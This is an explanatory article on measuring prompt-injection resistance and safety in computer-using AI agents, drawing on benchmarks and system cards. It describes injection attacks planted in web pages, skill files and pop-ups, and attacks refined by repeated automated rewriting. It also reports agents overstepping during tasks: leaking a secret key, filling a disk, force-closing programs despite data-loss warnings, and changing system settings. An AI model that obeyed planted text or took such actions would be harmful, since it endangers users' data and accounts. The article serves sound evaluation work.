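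In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) built a test of this kind with eight self-hosted sites, including a staff portal, a bank and a shop. Its 24 main tasks take 4 to 12 actions each. The planted texts contain markers, such as an invented employee number, that a program can look for in what the agent types and clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which received both screenshots and the accessibility tree, never obeyed the planted text in 140 runs, excluding a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. With that task included, they obeyed it in 2 of 158 runs. Saban varied the system prompt in 24 of the runs. Sonnet 4.6 completed every task in these runs without obeying the planted text, even when the prompt told it to follow notices on the page.

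Zero in 140 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%, but only for the texts Saban used. Earlier studies found much higher rates. Saban lists 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RedTeamCUA, which combines websites with a desktop. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, the figure is 58.3%, though it measures an intermediate step rather than the attacker's final goal. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. But Saban wrote the texts by hand from descriptions in the earlier papers, and some of the original tests used more effective wording that was found by automated search and never released. For four of the six papers Saban audited, the wording was unavailable and the main model had been retired, so nobody can repeat the original test.

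Real attackers can also revise a text that doesn't work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much this helps. They started mostly from planted texts that a browser agent had met on real websites, and ran 1,024 tasks in a sandbox with invented files, messages and private data. After each failed attempt, language models examined the run and rewrote the text, up to a total of 64 attempts per task. These are the attack success rates for five of the seven models tested:

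| Model | Original text | Up to 64 attempts | Goals that change only the agent's answer | Goals that change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |

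The last two columns divide the 64-attempt results by the attacker's goal. Every model looks safe against the original texts, and GPT-5.5 looks safest. When the attacker can revise the texts, Sonnet 5 is clearly the most resistant, especially when the attacker wants it to change something. The harmful actions weren't too difficult for it, since the older DeepSeek V3.1 carried out 90% of them. The higher rates assume an attacker who can see why each attempt failed. Someone who plants text on a website usually can't watch a stranger's agent, but could practise on their own copy of it.

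### Attack rates in system cards

Developers report some of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. When Anthropic released the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat described the company as the only AI developer that published such numbers. The figures below for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 4.5 from an Anthropic post about its browser extension, the one for Sonnet 4.6 from Saban's summary of its card, and the one for Opus 5 from The Decoder.

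| Model | Tool | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment, model alone | 8.0% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment, with safeguards | 1.4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 1, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 200, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Desktop | 200, with safeguards | 57.1% |
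| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code tools | 200, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | Repeated attempts | 1.29% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 = 63%
```

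Real attempts are rarely independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the same formula gives 86% after 10 attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200, but the measured rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 was 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed every time in others. In the *BrowseSafe++* results, the formula even ranks the models in the wrong order. From the success rates of the original texts, it predicts 73% for Sonnet 5 and 27% for GPT-5.5 after 64 attempts, but the measured rates were 31% and 65%. Evaluators therefore have to run the repeated attempts to find out what a persistent attacker could do.

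The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. A rate of 1.4% of attempts could mean that attacks succeed once or twice in 100 attempts in every scenario, or that they succeed every time in about one scenario in 70 and never in the rest. The first would be much worse for users, because an attacker who kept trying could succeed in any scenario.

The zero for Opus 5 is a large improvement on earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 failed in 49.36% of scenarios in the test where Sonnet 4.6 failed in 1.29%. However, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.8%, even if the scenarios resemble the attacks that users will face. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Claude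 Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), is newer than any model in the table.

Outside evaluators can have the safeguards on without intending to. By default, Anthropic runs classifiers on everything its browser tool returns, and when they flag a possible injection, the model is prompted to check whether the instruction came from the user. A test with this tool therefore measures the model and the classifiers together, unless the evaluator has asked Anthropic to switch the classifiers off. Anthropic says the classifiers don't suit some uses, such as runs without a person present. In an unattended evaluation, an agent that stops to ask for confirmation might never finish its task.

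False alarms can also be a drawback of a safeguard. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to detect injections, it wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. If an agent read 20 harmless pages and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95% (1 − 0.86²⁰). A small detector they trained for this task flagged only 1.35% of harmless pages when it read the pages' HTML, which would lower that chance to 24%.

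### Why the tool changes the result

Planted text can affect an agent only if the tool passes it to the model. Some text is invisible on the screen but present in the page's text, so an agent that reads the page receives it and one that works from screenshots doesn't. Words inside a picture reach the agent that works from screenshots but not the one that reads the page's text. With the "all" filter, Anthropic's browser tool can also pass on planted text that the agent would otherwise have had to scroll to. If fewer attacks succeed against an agent that works from screenshots, the reason may therefore only be that fewer of them reached the model.

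Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that each injected text appeared in four versions of the page: HTML, a simplified text format called Markdown, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. They then tested how well models could detect the injections, using the F1 score, which combines the share of injections found with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 100. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 with its best text version and 37.5 with screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score dropped less, from 83.2 to 78.7.

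These results don't show that agents obey more planted text when they work from screenshots. A model that can't read an instruction in an image can't follow it. Models often follow instructions they can recognise as attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed planted text during a task, the same model had flagged that text as an injection in a separate test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and obeyed the text on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

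The form of the attack also matters when agents read pages through screenshots. Saban reran part of VPI-Bench, a benchmark of visual attacks, on recent models. The agents attempted the harmful action in 1 of 30 runs with deceptive pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 when the attack text was part of the page's ordinary content. With so few runs, some of this gap could be due to chance.

A model's resistance to planted instructions in one tool is weak evidence that it will resist them in another. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 obeyed no planted text in Saban's browser tests but did much worse as coding agents. The most effective type of attack succeeded 100% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 79% against GPT-5.4, and the averages across attack types were 33% and 67%. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, by contrast, no attacks succeeded in coding and many did on the desktop. The two coding tests probably differ in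 where the text was planted. Saban's tests put it in skill files, which an agent loads to learn how to do a job. An agent is supposed to follow these files, so it has less reason to suspect them than to suspect a notice on a web page.

### Harmful requests

In a harmful-request test, the instruction comes from the user, who might ask the agent to go through a colleague's accounts and compile a record of where that colleague has been. The agent passes if it refuses. Evaluators should also include similar but legitimate requests, such as compiling the user's own travel history, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

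HackerNoon reports refusal rates from Anthropic's test of malicious computer use, which includes requests to automate surveillance and collect data without authorisation. Without additional safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of the requests, Opus 4.5 88.4%, Sonnet 4.5 86.1% and Haiku 4.5 77.7%. Refusal rates don't measure how much harm the models would have done, since an agent can accept a request and then fail to carry it out.

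A refusal rate from chat is a poor substitute for a test with the tools, because a model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out by clicking. In chat it would have to write out the harmful answer, while on a computer it can pursue the same aim through dozens of ordinary actions, such as opening a profile or copying an address. Saban cites work by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) that found that safe behaviour in text doesn't fully carry over to tool calls. Behaviour in chat and behaviour with tools can also change separately from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it refused malicious computer use about as often as they did and continued to help with legitimate security work.

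Some requests are bad ideas without being malicious. BLIND-ACT, a benchmark that Kodandaram and colleagues mention, tests agents on infeasible, ambiguous or inappropriate goals. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old customer records" from a folder where nothing shows which records are old. The agent should ask, and it fails if it picks a cutoff date and starts deleting. To measure ordinary success, the evaluator could give the same task with a cutoff date included. An agent that still asks for clarification is slow to act, which is safer than guessing but not very useful.

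### Damage during legitimate work

An agent can also cause harm when nobody wants it to. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes checks for this in some of its tasks. In one case, the agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, as instructed, but also published a secret key that was in one of the files. In another, the agent noticed that the machine had only about 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

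A scorer that checked only for the uploaded project or the finished audio could give full marks in both cases, so the developers run eight separate checks for severe side effects. Besides leaked keys and full disks, these cover damaged documents, unsafe programs left running, and weakened security settings, such as a user account with new administrator rights. The developers plant fake keys so that leaking them does no harm.

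Such checks detect only the kinds of damage that the developers anticipated. None of the eight would have caught the false police tip that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, for example. The developers also examined the trajectories of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for risky behaviour in general. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 108 for each model, in which they found it:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
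|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden data from a browser or program | 16 | 14 |
| Changing the system's set-up | 6 | 35 |
| Forcing programs to close | 11 | 12 |
| Reusing a login session to carry out actions | 7 | 5 |
| Using hidden programming interfaces | 6 | 3 |
| Changing a program's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |

The two models completed almost the same number of tasks, so greater success doesn't explain the difference in system changes. But the table counts risky methods, many of which may have done no harm. Forcing a frozen program to close is often reasonable, but much less so in one run the developers describe, where an agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored warnings about recovering documents. On a real computer, the user could have lost work. The developers conclude that agents tend to force their way past obstacles when they should stop or ask. The examples support this,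 although the counts alone can't show how often a careful person would have done the same.

### When inability looks like safety

An agent can have a low rate of harmful behaviour because it can do very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the planted texts in 20 of Saban's runs, the same result as the stronger models. But it completed the ordinary task in only one of those runs, so the result is almost no evidence that it would resist an attack if it could use the site properly.

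An agent's inability to do a task can also raise the measured rate of successful attacks. GPT-4o completed none of Saban's multi-step tasks because it kept clicking the same place without typing anything. One of its six runs still counted as a successful attack, since the planted text was meant to make the agent stop early, even though the run would have failed without that text.

A capable agent may also seem safe because it hesitates. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which studies a defence against injection, includes a test with simulated banking, travel and office tools. It reports that no attack succeeded against Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but that the agent often put off financial actions when details were incomplete. The researchers therefore told the agent that it had enough information and should act without asking. This made the test more informative about injection, but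 less representative of an agent that is allowed to ask questions.

The definition of a successful attack can also make an incapable agent look safe. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *macOSWorld*, added deceptive pop-up windows to 29 tasks on Apple computers. Each window had safe and deceptive buttons, and an attack succeeded only if the agent clicked a deceptive one, so an agent that couldn't click any button would have had a deception rate of zero. The two strongest agents, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were deceived by about 70% of the pop-ups. They completed 44% and 33% of the ordinary English-language tasks, while small research models completed less than 5%.

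As agents become more capable, they can therefore cause more harm even if they become less willing to. Suppose a weak agent starts to follow 40% of planted instructions but can finish only 10% of what it starts, while a stronger one starts to follow 10% and finishes 90%. The share of attacks that achieve their goal is:

```
weak agent:    40% × 10% = 4%
strong agent:  10% × 90% = 9%
```

The strong agent is riskier to use, even though it is much better at resisting planted text. Attempted attacks show its better resistance and completed attacks show the greater harm, so an evaluator needs to report both. Similarly, side effects can be measured by counting only the runs in which the damage was possible. If 10 of 100 runs leak a key but only 20 get as far as uploading the project, the agent leaks the key in half of the runs where it could.

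Evaluators can also limit the results to tasks the agent can complete, but this leaves fewer runs. When Saban did so for one set of attacks, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still obeyed none of the planted texts, but only 28 of the 40 runs remained. A result of zero in 28 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.
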